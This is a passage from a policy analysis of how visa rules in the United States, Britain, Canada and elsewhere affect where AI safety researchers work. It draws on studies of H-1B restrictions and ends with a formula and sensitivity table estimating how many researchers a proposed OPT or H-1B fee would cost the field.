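The Canadian figure combines a C$990 processing fee, listed in Canadim's *Canada to Update Immigration Fees for 2026*, with a C$600 fee for permanent residence. She would pay it only if Canada invited her to apply. The Australian fee is for 2025–26. Most of the British cost is a health service charge of £1,035 a year, paid in advance. For the HPI visa she would also pay an £880 application fee and £252 for a check on her degree, and show savings of £1,270, according to the government's guide, *High Potential Individual (HPI) visa*, as of December 2025. The three-week estimate is from Weightmans' *A guide to the High Potential Individual visa*; an application from inside Britain takes about eight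 weeks.

These sums are all small compared with the $100,000 charge on an H-1B petition, but the researcher usually has to pay them herself, whereas an employer pays for an H-1B.

### What happened when the United States cut H-1B visas

Britta Glennon, an economist at the Wharton School, studied what American multinationals did when they could not get the H-1B workers they wanted. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, published in 2024, links firms' visa applications to government data on their foreign subsidiaries. To estimate the effect of the restrictions, Glennon used the 2004 drop in the H-1B cap from 195,000 to 65,000, which hurt firms that relied on the visa more than it hurt similar firms that did not. She also used the 2007 and 2008 lotteries that decided which firms got their workers.

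Both methods showed that firms hired more people abroad, mainly in Canada, India and China, when they lost access to H-1B workers. On average, firms added about 0.4 foreign jobs for each visa they failed to get, and the most international firms added about 0.9.

Glennon counted jobs at subsidiaries, not people, so the result does not mean that 40% of the refused workers carried on with the same work abroad. A company that cannot bring an engineer from Bangalore to Seattle may hire somebody else in Vancouver. Some of the refused workers will also have found jobs at other firms, which the study would not count. The result is good evidence that the work moves abroad, but weaker evidence about where the refused workers go.

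It also applies more to large AI companies than to small non-profits. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have offices in London and could place a refused recruit there, whether she works on safety or capabilities. A non-profit with eight staff in Berkeley has no foreign subsidiary. It could employ her remotely, but she would lose the daily contact with colleagues that makes moving there attractive. If AI companies behave like the firms in Glennon's study, they would respond to an H-1B restriction by moving many of their researchers abroad, while small safety organisations would lose theirs.

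In *Third-Country Effects of U.S. Immigration Policy*, Agostina Brinatti and Xing Guo came closer to tracking the people the United States turned away. In 2017 the Trump administration told officials to examine H-1B petitions more strictly, and the refusal rate rose sharply. Workers of some nationalities and occupations had relied on the H-1B much more than others. Brinatti and Guo compared these groups' applications to Canada before and after the change. They estimated that skilled applications to Canada in 2018 were about 30% higher than they would have been without it. Canadian firms that were more exposed to the inflow grew and also employed more Canadian-born workers.

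The comparison is persuasive because a general improvement in Canada's appeal should have attracted all groups, not mainly those that American policy had hurt. However, it covers skilled workers of every kind, and some applicants to Canada may still hope to stay in the United States. More recently, in July 2023, Canada offered 10,000 open work permits to holders of American H-1B visas and received enough applications to fill the quota within two days. Many of these applicants probably wanted the permit as a backup, since they already had an American visa.

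The larger difficulty is that Canada's immigration system has changed. In 2018 Express Entry held general rounds every few weeks, and a score of about 440 was enough. The Stanford graduate would have scored 471 then, as she does now, and been invited almost at once. In 2026 there is no round she can enter. A new American restriction might still lead many people to consider Canada, but fewer of those in AI could get in without a job there first. The 30% estimate is best treated as an example of what can happen when a neighbouring country has an open route, not as a forecast of the next restriction's effect.

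### Where AI researchers said they would go

The best survey of AI researchers, reported in *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), predates the pandemic and ChatGPT. In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot, Baobao Zhang and colleagues questioned 524 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The United States was the most popular destination, followed by Britain, Canada, Switzerland and France.

Professional opportunities were the most common reason for choosing a country, ahead of lifestyle and culture, the political climate and personal relationships. Just under half of the researchers said a country's immigration policy mattered to them, and about a quarter called current immigration difficulties a deciding factor. Asked about the country where they worked, 69% of those in the United States called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to AI research, compared with 44% in Britain and 29% in Canada.

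The ranking probably still has some value, since the leading laboratories are largely in the same places. The answers about immigration are less reliable. Canada was at its most welcoming in 2019, and a researcher who called it an easy alternative then might not do so today.

Newer surveys tend to cover scientists in general. In March 2025 *Nature* asked its readers in the United States whether they were thinking of leaving, and about 75% of the 1,600 who answered said yes, many naming Europe or Canada. Readers angry about cuts to science had more reason to respond, and many who consider moving may never do so. No survey since 2021 seems to have asked a comparable sample of AI researchers, let alone safety researchers, where they would move.

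### Recruitment schemes since 2025

Several governments saw American visa restrictions and cuts to research funding as a chance to recruit. Their announcements are easier to find than evidence of who came.

In June 2025, Britain created a £54 million Global Talent Fund to recruit 60 to 80 researchers from abroad and cover their relocation and research costs for five years. That November, it roughly doubled the number of universities whose graduates qualify for the HPI visa. The fund is small, and only part of it is for AI. The visa change could bring many more people, because applicants need no grant or approval from a selection panel, but they can also take jobs outside research, such as in banking.

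Canada's programme is much bigger. In December 2025 the government promised up to C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers from abroad. Eight months later, visa processing delays were still causing trouble for researchers, according to *Canada Invests in Top Global Researchers But Visa Delays Persist* (Campbell, 2026). A funded post would solve the Stanford graduate's problem in Express Entry by giving her the Canadian experience she lacks, but the programme will not help people who want to work outside a university.

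The European Union set aside €500 million for 2025 to 2027 through Choose Europe for Science, mostly for research grants. It cannot offer a common talent visa because member states control who settles. The nearest equivalent, the EU Blue Card, requires a job offer. Since June 2024, Germany has offered an Opportunity Card that lets qualified graduates come for up to a year to look for work.

Far more scientists applied to one French scheme than moved to France through it. In March 2025, Aix-Marseille University offered American scientists three years of funding, and it received nearly 300 applications for about 20 places. The first eight researchers arrived that June. They came from many fields, and the scheme was not specific to AI.

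China announced the K visa in August 2025 and introduced it on 1 October, less than two weeks after Trump imposed the $100,000 charge. It is for young people in science and technology, and applicants need no Chinese employer or invitation. The rules as published allowed academic exchange, business and starting a company, but left unclear whether a holder could take an ordinary job. Many Chinese internet users objected that the country's own graduates were already short of work. The Chinese government does not appear to have published a count of K visas issued, so we can't tell whether the visa has brought in any AI researchers who would otherwise have gone to the United States.

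Migration data give a rough check on all of these schemes together. In Stanford HAI's figures for 2025, the United States still gained the most AI authors and inventors, about 300. If most of the people who stopped coming to the United States had gone to one rival, such as Britain or Canada, that country should have gained far more than that. Those people may instead have stayed at home or spread across many countries. The data barely cover China, so a large flow there remains possible.

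### Which destinations have safety jobs

A researcher whom the United States turns away stays in AI safety only if someone elsewhere can employ or supervise her, and few cities have many people who can do that.

London is the clear exception, since the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research are based there and MATS places some of its fellows there. A researcher on an HPI visa can apply to several organisations without needing a sponsor, and can move to a different one after a few months.

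Canada has strong mentors, but its immigration system does not give researchers a route to all of them. Yoshua Bengio works in Montreal, where in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that designs safer AI systems. Express Entry is only for people who intend to live outside Quebec, which selects its own skilled immigrants, so the Stanford graduate could not use it to join LawZero even if she had the points. The University of Toronto has professors who work on AI safety, and a postdoc with one of them would let her enter the new researchers' category after a year. This route is a good second choice after London for someone who wants to stay in a university, but a poor one for someone who wants to join an evaluation organisation.

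Continental Europe offers more cities to choose from, but fewer opportunities in each. Zurich has a leading technical university and offices of several American AI companies, but Switzerland is outside the EU and limits work permits for most non-Europeans. Paris, Berlin and Tübingen have small safety groups. Australia has a handful of safety researchers, mainly in Sydney and Melbourne, which its easiest points-tested visa excludes.

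China has serious safety research at places such as Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so a Chinese graduate who goes home after the United States turns her away may well find a supervisor. She would have much more trouble working with American companies or their unreleased models. Foreigners who don't speak Chinese would find it hard to work in China.

Grants can help some researchers whom visas do not. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, funds alignment research in Britain and other countries, so a researcher in Sydney could apply without moving. This suits an established scientist with her own laboratory. A new graduate also needs regular supervision, and video calls with a mentor nine time zones away are a weak substitute for working in the same office.

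Safety researchers with degrees from highly ranked universities therefore have a good alternative in London, for three years at least. The field is most likely to lose people whose doctorates are from universities not on the British list and whose records are too short for a Global Talent visa. They would need an employer willing to sponsor them, and in Canada or Australia they would compete for places with everyone else of their age and education.

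## Does visa status steer people into or out of safety research?

Visa rules can affect what a foreign researcher works on. In the United States, a university can sponsor her at any time of year, a start-up has to enter her in a lottery, and a grant with no employer behind it usually won't get her a work visa. Safety research happens in all three settings, so the rules could push her towards it or away from it. Nobody seems to have compared the shares of visa holders and citizens who go into safety. The evidence comes instead from safety organisations' hiring rules and from studies of other scientists.

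### Getting to a fellowship

MATS has said that about half of its fellows are international. That is not far below the 57.7% of American computing doctorates that people on temporary visas earned in 2024. If visa problems kept most foreigners out of safety training, the MATS figure should be much lower. The comparison is rough because MATS recruits worldwide, and some of its international fellows may already have a green card or the right to live in Britain.

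MATS provides J-1 visas for fellows who come to Berkeley. Those who cannot get one can probably work from its London office, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, but MATS offers no visa support there. London is therefore an alternative only for people who are already allowed to live in Britain or can get a British visa on their own.

Suppose a Nigerian engineer with a master's degree from Lagos gets an offer in early to mid-November for the MATS cohort that starts on 19 January 2027. If an American consulate refuses her a visa in mid-December, she has about five weeks to find another way to take part. Britain's High Potential Individual (HPI) visa takes about three weeks, but her university is not on the eligible list. A Stanford graduate in the same position could get an HPI visa, though she can hold it only once and would have to start it for a 12-week fellowship. The Nigerian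 engineer would probably have to ask to work from home, which depends mainly on her mentor. If allowed, she would keep her place but lose the daily contact with other fellows that MATS considers a core part of the programme.

The J-1 also makes it harder to try safety research part-time. MATS expects 40 hours a week and occasionally accepts 20 from exceptional candidates with other commitments, but not from anyone who needs a J-1 to take part in the United States. An American software engineer might keep her job part-time while she finds out whether safety research suits her. A colleague on an H-1B could not accept the $1,600 weekly stipend, because only her sponsor may pay her. If she switched to a J-1, she would have to join full-time and give up her job.

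Some J-1 holders must also spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or a green card. According to the US State Department's *Exchange Visitor Skills List*, this rule applies to people whose programme received money from the US government or their home government, people who received graduate medical training in the United States, and people with skills that the State Department has listed as needed in their country.

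The J-1 visa's two-year home residence requirement has been a much smaller problem for AI researchers since December 2024, when the State Department removed China, India, Brazil, Turkey and South Korea from the skills list. The change also covers people who came earlier, according to MIT's *J-1 Exchange Visitor Skills List updated*. MATS pays its fellows from private funds, so an Indian fellow can now normally move from a J-1 to an H-1B without first spending two years in India. The State Department intends to review the list every three years, however, and could put countries back on it.

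A fellow still subject to the rule can return to the United States on other visas, according to Northeastern University's *212(e) Two-Year Home Residency Requirement*. She can come back as a doctoral student, or on an O-1 if her record is strong enough. Without a waiver, she cannot take an H-1B job, even at a university exempt from the cap. For a young researcher without an O-1 record, the rule therefore favours a doctorate over a job at a safety non-profit.

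### What each kind of employer can offer

| Source of work | Visas it can sponsor | Exempt from the H-1B cap? | Citizenship or clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory in the US | H-1B through the lottery, O-1, green card | No | No general requirement |
| US university | H-1B at any time, J-1, O-1, green card | Yes | Rarely for the post, but often for government grants |
| US safety non-profit | H-1B, O-1, green card | Only if it qualifies as a research body or has ties to a university | No general requirement |
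| US government AI institute | None for its own staff, who must be citizens | Exemption makes no difference | Citizenship |
| UK government AI institute | British work visa | Not applicable | Almost any nationality for technical jobs, but some need clearance |
| Independent grant | None without an employer or, for the O-1, an agent | No | Depends on the funder |

METR appears to qualify for the cap exemption as a research organisation. METR (2026) tells applicants for an infrastructure job that it "can likely sponsor a cap-exempt H-1B visa", and makes the same offer for research jobs. A non-profit that mainly campaigns for AI regulation would not qualify unless it had ties to a university or research body.

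The exemption depends on the employer, so a worker can lose it by changing jobs. Amuedo-Dorantes and Furtado (2019) point out in *Settling for Academia?* that an IT technician at a non-profit research organisation is exempt, while a research scientist at a company is not. If METR sponsored our researcher outside the cap and she later wanted to join Anthropic, she would have to enter the lottery. Someone who had already been selected in the lottery through Anthropic could move to METR without entering again, and generally would not have to re-enter if she later returned to a company.

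This helps safety non-profits keep foreign staff whom richer companies might otherwise hire away. But a graduate who foresees the problem has a reason to start at a company, where winning the lottery once gives her more freedom later. It is unclear whether the cap brings more people into safety non-profits or discourages them from starting there.

Sponsoring a work visa also does not mean that an employer will sponsor a green card. According to Ellis' *Center for AI Safety — Visa Sponsorship*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, filed three H-1B wage declarations with the Department of Labor in 2023 and two in 2025, but no applications for the labour certification that most green cards need. Perhaps nobody on its small staff asked for a green card. A researcher born in India would still want to know whether an employer will sponsor her before she accepts an offer, because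 her wait for a green card starts only when somebody files for her or, if she is eligible, when she petitions for herself.

A different drawback of universities is that many American government grants exclude people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, according to *The ineligibility barrier for international researchers in US academia* (Elias, Sompiyachoke and colleagues, 2024). A foreign postdoc who wants to study deception in language models may therefore be unable to apply for her own grant and have to work on whatever her professor's grant covers. Private safety funders can set their own rules. If they accept foreign applicants, they may draw a few people into safety who are excluded from government programmes, though nobody appears to have tested this.

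### The American and British government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISSI, test the most powerful AI models for dangerous abilities, often before companies release them. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. CAISSI, which is part of the standards agency NIST and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, employs only US citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

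The British institute could immediately sponsor a foreigner who has just finished a doctorate at Berkeley, but for her the American rule is close to a permanent bar. She would need a green card first and then, in most cases, another five years before she could apply for citizenship. If she was born in India, the wait for a green card could take up most of her career.

The American citizenship rule also shrinks the pool of people the government can hire. When CAISI looked for a biologist to lead its tests of whether language models could help with chemical or biological weapons, it used a fast hiring procedure meant for jobs with a "severe shortage of candidates" (NIST's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*). Foreigners may have other ways to contribute. In December 2025 NIST said that it would also work with experts through guest-researcher arrangements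 and non-profits, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. NIST does not say whether the citizenship rule, which covers employment, extends to guests.

The British institute is less open than its general policy suggests, because some of its research requires security clearance. Every recruit must pass a basic identity and criminal-record check. UK AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for researchers who could investigate misbehaviour by AI agents, also states a strong preference for people eligible for a counter-terrorist check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain. UK AISI's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* requires the next level, Security Clearance, which usually has the same residence requirement. The highest level, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten years of residence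 or more. UK AISI's *Research Scientist* required it for a chemical and biological research post and warned that this largely restricted the job to British nationals.

Nationality affects which safety problems a foreign researcher at the institute can work on. She could probably study how to control an AI agent soon after arriving, but not how much a model knows about making a pathogen. If she came on a three-year HPI visa, she would normally become eligible for Security Clearance only in her third year. A foreigner who did her doctorate in Britain would already have lived there long enough to be eligible.

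UK AISI's non-technical jobs follow the ordinary civil service nationality rules, which favour citizens of Commonwealth countries and people with permanent residence. An Indian applicant for an operations job therefore meets the rules, while an American usually does not unless she has settled in Britain. Neither institute's latest careers page advertised technical research jobs, and none of CAISSI's six teams was hiring at the end of September 2026.

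### Living on a grant

Independent research suits people who have a promising idea but no institution that wants to employ them. More than a third of the MATS alumni who were doing alignment research in 2024 worked independently. A citizen needs only funding to do this, but a foreigner also needs a visa that does not depend on a job.

One independent alignment researcher from Canada asked online how to settle in the United States or Britain. Canadians can use a special American work visa, but only if they have a job. The researcher could have lived in London for two years without a job, but thought it a gamble to move there because they might then have to leave. One suggestion was to ask whether a university would sponsor someone with their own funding. The researcher was also content to stay in Canada and work with colleagues remotely. In that case, the visa problem would reduce conversation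 within the field, but the researcher would still be working in it.

A master's student in Britain wanted to spend a year or two on independent research before applying for a good machine-learning doctorate, but thought the visa rules made this impractical. Going back to software engineering would have provided a sponsor, but would have meant several years away from safety. The student could also have done a doctorate in theoretical computer science at the same university, on questions that might or might not help with AI safety. The post-study work permit would have allowed independent research, but the student could get it only once and might have wanted it after a doctorate. The student eventually leaned towards using the permit straight away and looking for a sponsored job before finishing the doctorate.

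Both people chose to write about their problems, so their cases cannot show how common such problems are. But the second case illustrates how visa rules can push a person towards different research even if that person stays in the same country. The student could have stayed in Britain by taking the software job or the theoretical doctorate, but neither was their first choice.

Hosting arrangements can solve part of the problem. A university or a qualifying non-profit can sponsor an independent researcher if it employs her and receives the grant on her behalf. The host then has to supervise her, pay her the required wage and accept legal responsibility for the job. A small grant for six months of exploratory work would rarely justify that effort.

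### "Settling" for a university job

The best study of how the H-1B cap affects people's choice of employer is by Amuedo-Dorantes and Furtado, who used the 2004 cut in the cap, which did not apply to universities. They took data from three government surveys of people who first came to the United States as students, and compared graduates from the five countries whose citizens had alternative work visas (Canada, Mexico, Chile, Singapore and, from 2005, Australia) to graduates from all other countries.

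| Share working in academia | Graduated before 2004 | Graduated in 2004 or later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From countries that depend on the H-1B | 17.1% | 31.6% | +14.5 points |
| From countries with another work visa | 19.2% | 22.0% | +2.8 points |

The two changes differ by 11.7 percentage points, partly because of differences in degrees, subjects and personal circumstances. Adjusting for these reduces the estimated effect of the cap to 7.1 points, or about 31% of the average share in academia. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 1 to 13 points, partly because only 536 of the 9,626 people in the sample came from the five countries with alternatives.

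The effect varied widely by degree. It was almost 17 points for people with only a bachelor's degree and about 5 points for master's graduates, though the latter estimate is uncertain. For people with doctorates it was half a point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Amuedo-Dorantes and Furtado infer that people with doctorates go into academia for reasons unrelated to visa rules.

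Affected graduates in academia became more likely to work outside their own field, while those in companies did not. The graduates in academia seem to have taken jobs that did not match their training because those jobs came with a visa. There was no sign that foreign students took more postgraduate degrees to prepare for academic careers.

The surveys covered only people still in the United States, so the share in academia could also have risen because people who wanted company jobs went home. To check this, Amuedo-Dorantes and Furtado also looked at the number of graduates in each sector. Relative to the comparison group, the number of affected graduates in academia rose by 62%, and the number in companies did not clearly fall. Departures are therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, though this does not rule them out.

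Neufeld's argument that universities become a "default sanctuary" for skilled immigrants applies much more to some graduates than to others. A person with a doctorate in interpretability probably chooses between Berkeley and Google DeepMind mainly for reasons other than visas. An engineer with a bachelor's degree, who might build the software safety researchers use to run experiments, is more likely to go wherever she can get a visa.

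A cap-exempt safety non-profit could benefit from this. If an engineer loses the lottery at Google and METR can sponsor her, METR may get someone it could not have attracted on salary. But she may have little interest in safety and leave as soon as she has a green card. The study also covers people who graduated by 2013. Today's STEM graduates have longer work permits and so more attempts at the lottery, which may weaken the pressure.

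### Why foreign doctorates avoid start-ups

Research on start-ups gives small safety organisations more reason to worry. For *Why foreign STEM PhDs are unlikely to work for US technology startups*, Roach and Skrentny (2019) surveyed 2,324 people during their doctorates at leading American universities and followed them into their first jobs. Among those who went into industrial research and development, 15.8% of the Americans worked at a start-up, compared with 6.8% of the foreigners.

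Foreigners were as likely as Americans to apply to start-ups and to receive offers from them, but 56% less likely to work at one after getting an offer. For example, if 50% of Americans with such offers accepted them, about 22% of foreigners would.

Foreigners' preferences do not explain the difference. Lefkowitz reports in *Visa Concerns Deter Foreign-Born PhDs from Working in Startups* that, while still students, they had expressed more interest in start-ups than Americans, more tolerance for risk and less concern about high pay. Foreign doctoral students are more likely than Americans to want to found a company, but less likely to do so after they graduate.

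The most telling evidence is that foreigners who began at an established firm and later got a green card were more likely to move to a start-up than to another established firm. This suggests that some had wanted to work at a start-up all along. It could also reflect age and savings, since people usually get a green card some years into their careers. The study did not directly link visa rules to hiring, and differences in sponsorship explained only part of the gap.

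The gap is much smaller among physicists than across all fields. According to Physics World, 15.2% of American physicists and 10.9% of foreign physicists went to start-ups. Physicists are a common source of recruits to AI safety, but the study does not cover safety researchers separately.

For-profit safety start-ups, several of which MATS alumni have founded, have the same disadvantages as the firms in this study. They can expect to lose some foreign candidates to Google or Anthropic after making them offers. Unlike a start-up, a research non-profit of the same size can offer an H-1B without a lottery. It may still lose candidates if it has never sponsored anyone or has money for only a year.

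Most foreign PhD graduates are trying to get a green card. Nearly all begin on OPT, and about two thirds then go through an H-1B to a green card (Roach and Skrentny 2021, *How Visas for PhDs—And the Immigrants Who Use Them—Propel the Innovation Economy*). A candidate who expects to spend several years on this route will want an employer that is likely to last, which many safety organisations with five staff cannot promise.

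The same finding suggests that granting green cards sooner to foreigners who already live in the United States could increase independent and early-stage safety work without admitting anyone new. Some would probably leave large companies for smaller organisations, and a few might live on grants. The study does not indicate how many would choose safety, and green cards would equally free people to join capabilities start-ups.

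### Leaving a job or a country

A foreign researcher who wants to move into safety usually has to leave the employer that sponsors her. If she resigns first, the 60-day grace period begins. She can reduce the risk of running out of time by staying until her next employer has filed a petition. An H-1B worker can normally start the new job once the petition is filed, without waiting for a decision.

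That works for a planned move between two employers, but people often enter safety research by resigning, reading for a few months, trying a project and applying to a fellowship. Applications for MATS's winter 2027 cohort were due by 6 September, and applicants could expect an answer in early to mid-November. An H-1B worker who resigned on the day of the deadline would have reached the end of her 60 days on 5 November, around when the first offers went out. The programme would not have started until January.

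Changing jobs may also set back her green card application. A new employer usually has to restart the labour certification, although she can often keep her place in the queue if the government has already approved her old employer's petition. Such obstacles probably help explain why, in figures Borjas cites, H-1B workers change jobs less than half as often as similarly educated workers.

A foreign researcher can move from a capabilities team to a safety team at the same company much more easily than she can change employers, because her sponsor stays the same. The rules therefore favour safety research inside the large laboratories over research at the outside organisations that examine those laboratories. They also make it harder for a foreign safety researcher at a laboratory to leave for a capabilities start-up, so sponsorship can keep people in safety research as well as out of it.

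A researcher who travels abroad can keep a US job and still be unable to return. Zifan Wang, a research scientist at Meta with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, had studied and worked in the United States for about seven years before visiting family in China. Wang needed a new O-1 visa stamp to return and did not get it, according to NDTV's *Unexpected And Crazy*. An approved O-1 petition does not guarantee re-entry, because a consulate decides separately whether to issue the visa.

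Wang moved from San Francisco to London and wrote of looking forward to "chatting with people here working on AI and AI safety". The United States lost an experienced researcher. Whether safety research gained anything depends on what Wang did next, since wanting to meet people in the field does not mean moving into it. But London had many such people to meet, and Wang would have been much less likely to find as many in most of the other cities where Meta might have sent a scientist without an American visa.

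## How many safety researchers would a visa change add or remove?

To estimate how a visa rule changes the number of safety researchers, we count the people it keeps out, then subtract those who do safety research abroad instead and the newcomers to the field who fill the vacant jobs. The data for both steps are poor, but the calculation shows which gaps matter most.

### The formula and an invented example

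Let D be the number of people a visa change stops from starting safety work in a country each year:

D = N × f × e × p

N is the number of researchers who would start safety work in the country in a year without the visa change, and f is the share of them who are foreign. Of those foreign researchers, e is the share who rely on the affected visa route, and p is the chance that the change stops a given person who relies on that route.

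The losses are then:

- World loss = D × (1 − d − r)
- Country's own loss = D × (1 − r)

A share d of the people stopped by the visa change do safety work elsewhere, in positions that would not otherwise exist. A share r of the positions they leave open go to people who would not otherwise have entered the field.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 300 people a year start safety work in a country and half of them are foreign. Of the foreigners, 60% rely on one work permit, and a new restriction has a 30% chance of stopping each of them:

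D = 300 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 27

If d is 0.4 and r is 0.3, about 11 of the 27 researchers do safety work abroad, and newcomers fill about 8 of the empty places. The country therefore loses about 19 researchers (27 × 0.7), and the world loses about 8 (27 × 0.3).

The world loss is zero when d + r = 1. With d at 0.4 and r at 0.6, for example, the country still loses about 11 researchers but the world loses none. If r rises to 0.7, the world gains about three.

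The formula slightly overstates the country's own loss, because an experienced researcher from London might take one of the vacant jobs. Britain would then lose a researcher, but the country would not.

The value of d also has to describe the people whom the change stops, who may differ from other foreign researchers. A Stanford graduate can probably find another way to stay in the United States, and she can get a British visa if she can't. Suppose that half the people on a route are like her, with p = 0.2 and d = 0.5, while the other half have degrees from less famous universities, with p = 0.6 and d = 0.1. If r is 0.4, using the average p and d in the formula understates the world loss by a quarter, because most of the people stopped are in the second group, which has fewer alternatives.

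### Making OPT unaffordable

The Department of Homeland Security's proposed fee would add $100,000 to the cost of three years of OPT. To estimate the fee's effect on safety research, we need a value for each input.

The 2025 headcount of about 600, growing at 21% a year, implies about 126 additional safety researchers a year worldwide. Roughly 60% of those counted work for US-based organisations, so N, the number added each year in the United States, is about 75. That is probably too low, since the headcount misses many researchers and growth figures leave out people who replace leavers. For a higher estimate, MATS's *Summer 2026* gives a cohort size of 120. Three such cohorts a year, with 75% of fellows entering the field, would supply 270 people, though some would work in Britain and others were already in safety. A range of 75 to 300, with a central estimate of 150, seems reasonable.

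The only figure for f from safety research is MATS's statement that about half its fellows are international. For e, Clemens (2026) reports in *Taxes on High-Skill Immigration* that 82% of the foreign STEM graduates who stay to work on OPT or go directly to an H-1B use OPT. The share among foreign safety researchers must be lower, because some studied abroad and arrive on a J-1 or O-1. If 60% of foreign safety researchers studied in the United States, e is 0.6 × 0.82, or about 0.5.

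The value of p depends on who ends up paying. Clemens estimates the effect of a $100,000 charge on the number of bachelor's and master's graduates who start OPT:

- If students pay, the number falls by at least 19%.
- If universities pay, it falls by about four fifths.
- If employers pay, it falls by between two fifths and three quarters.

The estimate for students is based on how enrolment responds to tuition. When the price of an American degree rises by 10%, the number of foreign graduates falls by 2% to 3%. A student who would not have enrolled if her degree had cost $100,000 more would not pay $100,000 for the OPT work permit alone. The $100,000 charge must therefore deter at least as many people from OPT as a $100,000 rise in the price of a degree would deter from enrolling.

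The estimate for universities assumes that they will not pay more for a graduate than they earned from teaching her. Their own statements support this. *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions* (Alonso, 2026) reports that dozens of institutions told the government they could not afford the fee.

For employers, Clemens uses a simple demand curve:

share of hires that remain = ((yearly cost of a worker + yearly charge) ÷ yearly cost of a worker)^ε

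The exponent ε measures how strongly employers respond to price, and Clemens uses values from −3 to −5, based on the limited research on H-1B hiring. The same formula can roughly compare the effect on different safety employers. Suppose a researcher costs a non-profit $150,000 a year and an AI laboratory $750,000, including benefits. Spread over three years, the charge adds about $33,300 a year. The non-profit would then make 45% to 63% fewer such hires, and the laboratory 12% to 20% fewer. A non-profit with a fixed grant might have to stop such hiring altogether, which the formula doesn't account for.

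Clemens leaves out people with doctorates, partly because they can more easily get a J-1, an O-1 or a green card for extraordinary ability. Surveys suggest that many would still leave. NAFSA's *Navigating Policy Uncertainties of Post Study Employment* (2026) reports that 49% of doctoral students who expected to stay in the country said they would be unlikely to try to stay under tighter rules. That figure seems to come from the survey of current students that Clemens and colleagues used in *Brain Freeze*. About half the respondents were doctoral students and a quarter were postdocs, according to the Institute for Progress's *2025 Surveys on International Talent Pipelines* (2025). They therefore resemble safety researchers more closely than bachelor's and master's graduates do, but the survey recorded only what they intended to do.

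A fall in OPT use is also larger than p, because some people who lose OPT will find another visa. A middle value of 0.4 for p allows for this.

The evidence is weakest for d and r. Britta Glennon found that multinationals added about 0.4 foreign jobs for each H-1B visa they failed to get, which suggests a d of around 0.4 for large companies. Small safety organisations have no foreign offices, however, so 0.3 seems a better middle value. For r, studies of H-1B lotteries reach opposite conclusions. MATS has a waiting list, but some people on it will enter safety research anyway and so do not count as replacements.

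The last column below gives the world loss when one input moves from the bottom to the top of its range and the others stay at their middle values. A negative number is a gain.

| Input | Low, middle, high | Basis | World loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, yearly entrants in the US | 75, 150, 300 | Guessed from the headcount and fellowships | 2.3 to 9.0 |
| f, foreign share | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | Measured, but only at MATS | 3.6 to 5.4 |
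| e, share relying on OPT | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | Borrowed from STEM graduates, then adjusted by guesswork | 2.7 to 7.2 |
| p, chance of being stopped | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | Borrowed from bachelor's and master's graduates | 2.3 to 9.0 |
| d, new safety work elsewhere | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | Borrowed from multinationals | 7.5 to 1.5 |
| r, places filled by newcomers | 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 | Guessed | 9.0 to −1.5 |

With every input at its middle value, the fee stops 15 people a year. The United States loses nine of its 150 entrants, or 6%. The world loses four or five, which is about 2% of all entrants if 60% of them start in the United States. N cancels out of these percentages, so they are somewhat more reliable than the numbers of people.

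The worldwide result depends most on r. Changing r alone can turn a loss of nine researchers into a small gain, so a study of what happens to rejected fellowship applicants would improve the estimate more than better visa statistics would. The American loss is more sensitive to N and p, and changing either one could put it anywhere from about five to 18.

The error is much larger if several inputs are wrong in the same direction. With N, f, e and p all at the top of their ranges, the fee would stop 115 people a year. The world would then lose 92 researchers if d and r were both low, or gain 35 if both were high. Neither extreme is likely, but a range this wide is a good reason not to quote the middle estimate on its own.

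### An H-1B fee that exempts research non-profits

DHS's proposed fee of $103,265 for each H-1B worker under the annual cap would not apply to universities or qualifying research non-profits, so it would affect a smaller share of foreign safety researchers than the OPT fee. On the 2025 list, roughly 30% of the people at US-based organisations work for companies. That suggests an e of 0.3, though this is mostly a guess. The true value could be as high as 0.6 because the list probably undercounts safety staff at the laboratories, or as low as 0.2 because some company researchers use the O-1.

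A fee of about $100,000 would lead employers in general to seek far fewer H-1B workers. In five analyses assembled by the Institute for Progress, the estimated fall in demand ranges from 63% to 91%. The highest figure comes from petitions for workers abroad while the 2025 charge was in force. That fall grew from 81% in the charge's first full month to over 97% in the last, so employers were evidently not adjusting to the charge, as they would have if the fall were the short-term shock DHS considers it to be. Some, however, may have been waiting for the courts to strike the charge down.

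Another of the five, Institute for Progress' *July 2026 H1B Duty Survey* (2026), covered only 16 organisations, whose median expected cut was 77.5%. Each had filed at least 25 new H-1B petitions in a year, so they were much larger sponsors than most safety organisations. The survey question also concerned a charge with no exemption for universities or research bodies.

These falls in demand would not cause equal falls in the number of workers, because far more people enter the H-1B lottery than can win it. The Institute for Progress calculates that demand would have to fall by more than 65% before any of the 85,000 places went unused. In four of its five analyses, demand would fall that far. There would then be no need for a lottery, and anyone whose employer paid could get a visa.

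A well-paid safety researcher at a large laboratory might even benefit. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026) assumes that an employer enters a worker in the lottery only if she is worth the fee, and a laboratory that already pays her several times that much each year would probably pay it. The table combines DHS's earlier projections for the wage-weighted lottery with guesses that laboratories would always pay the fee and that safety start-ups would pay it for one researcher in five.

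| Researcher | Chance of an H-1B over three lotteries | Chance with the fee |
|---|---|---|
| At a large laboratory, top wage level | 94% | 100% |
| At a safety start-up, second-lowest wage level | 67% | 20% |

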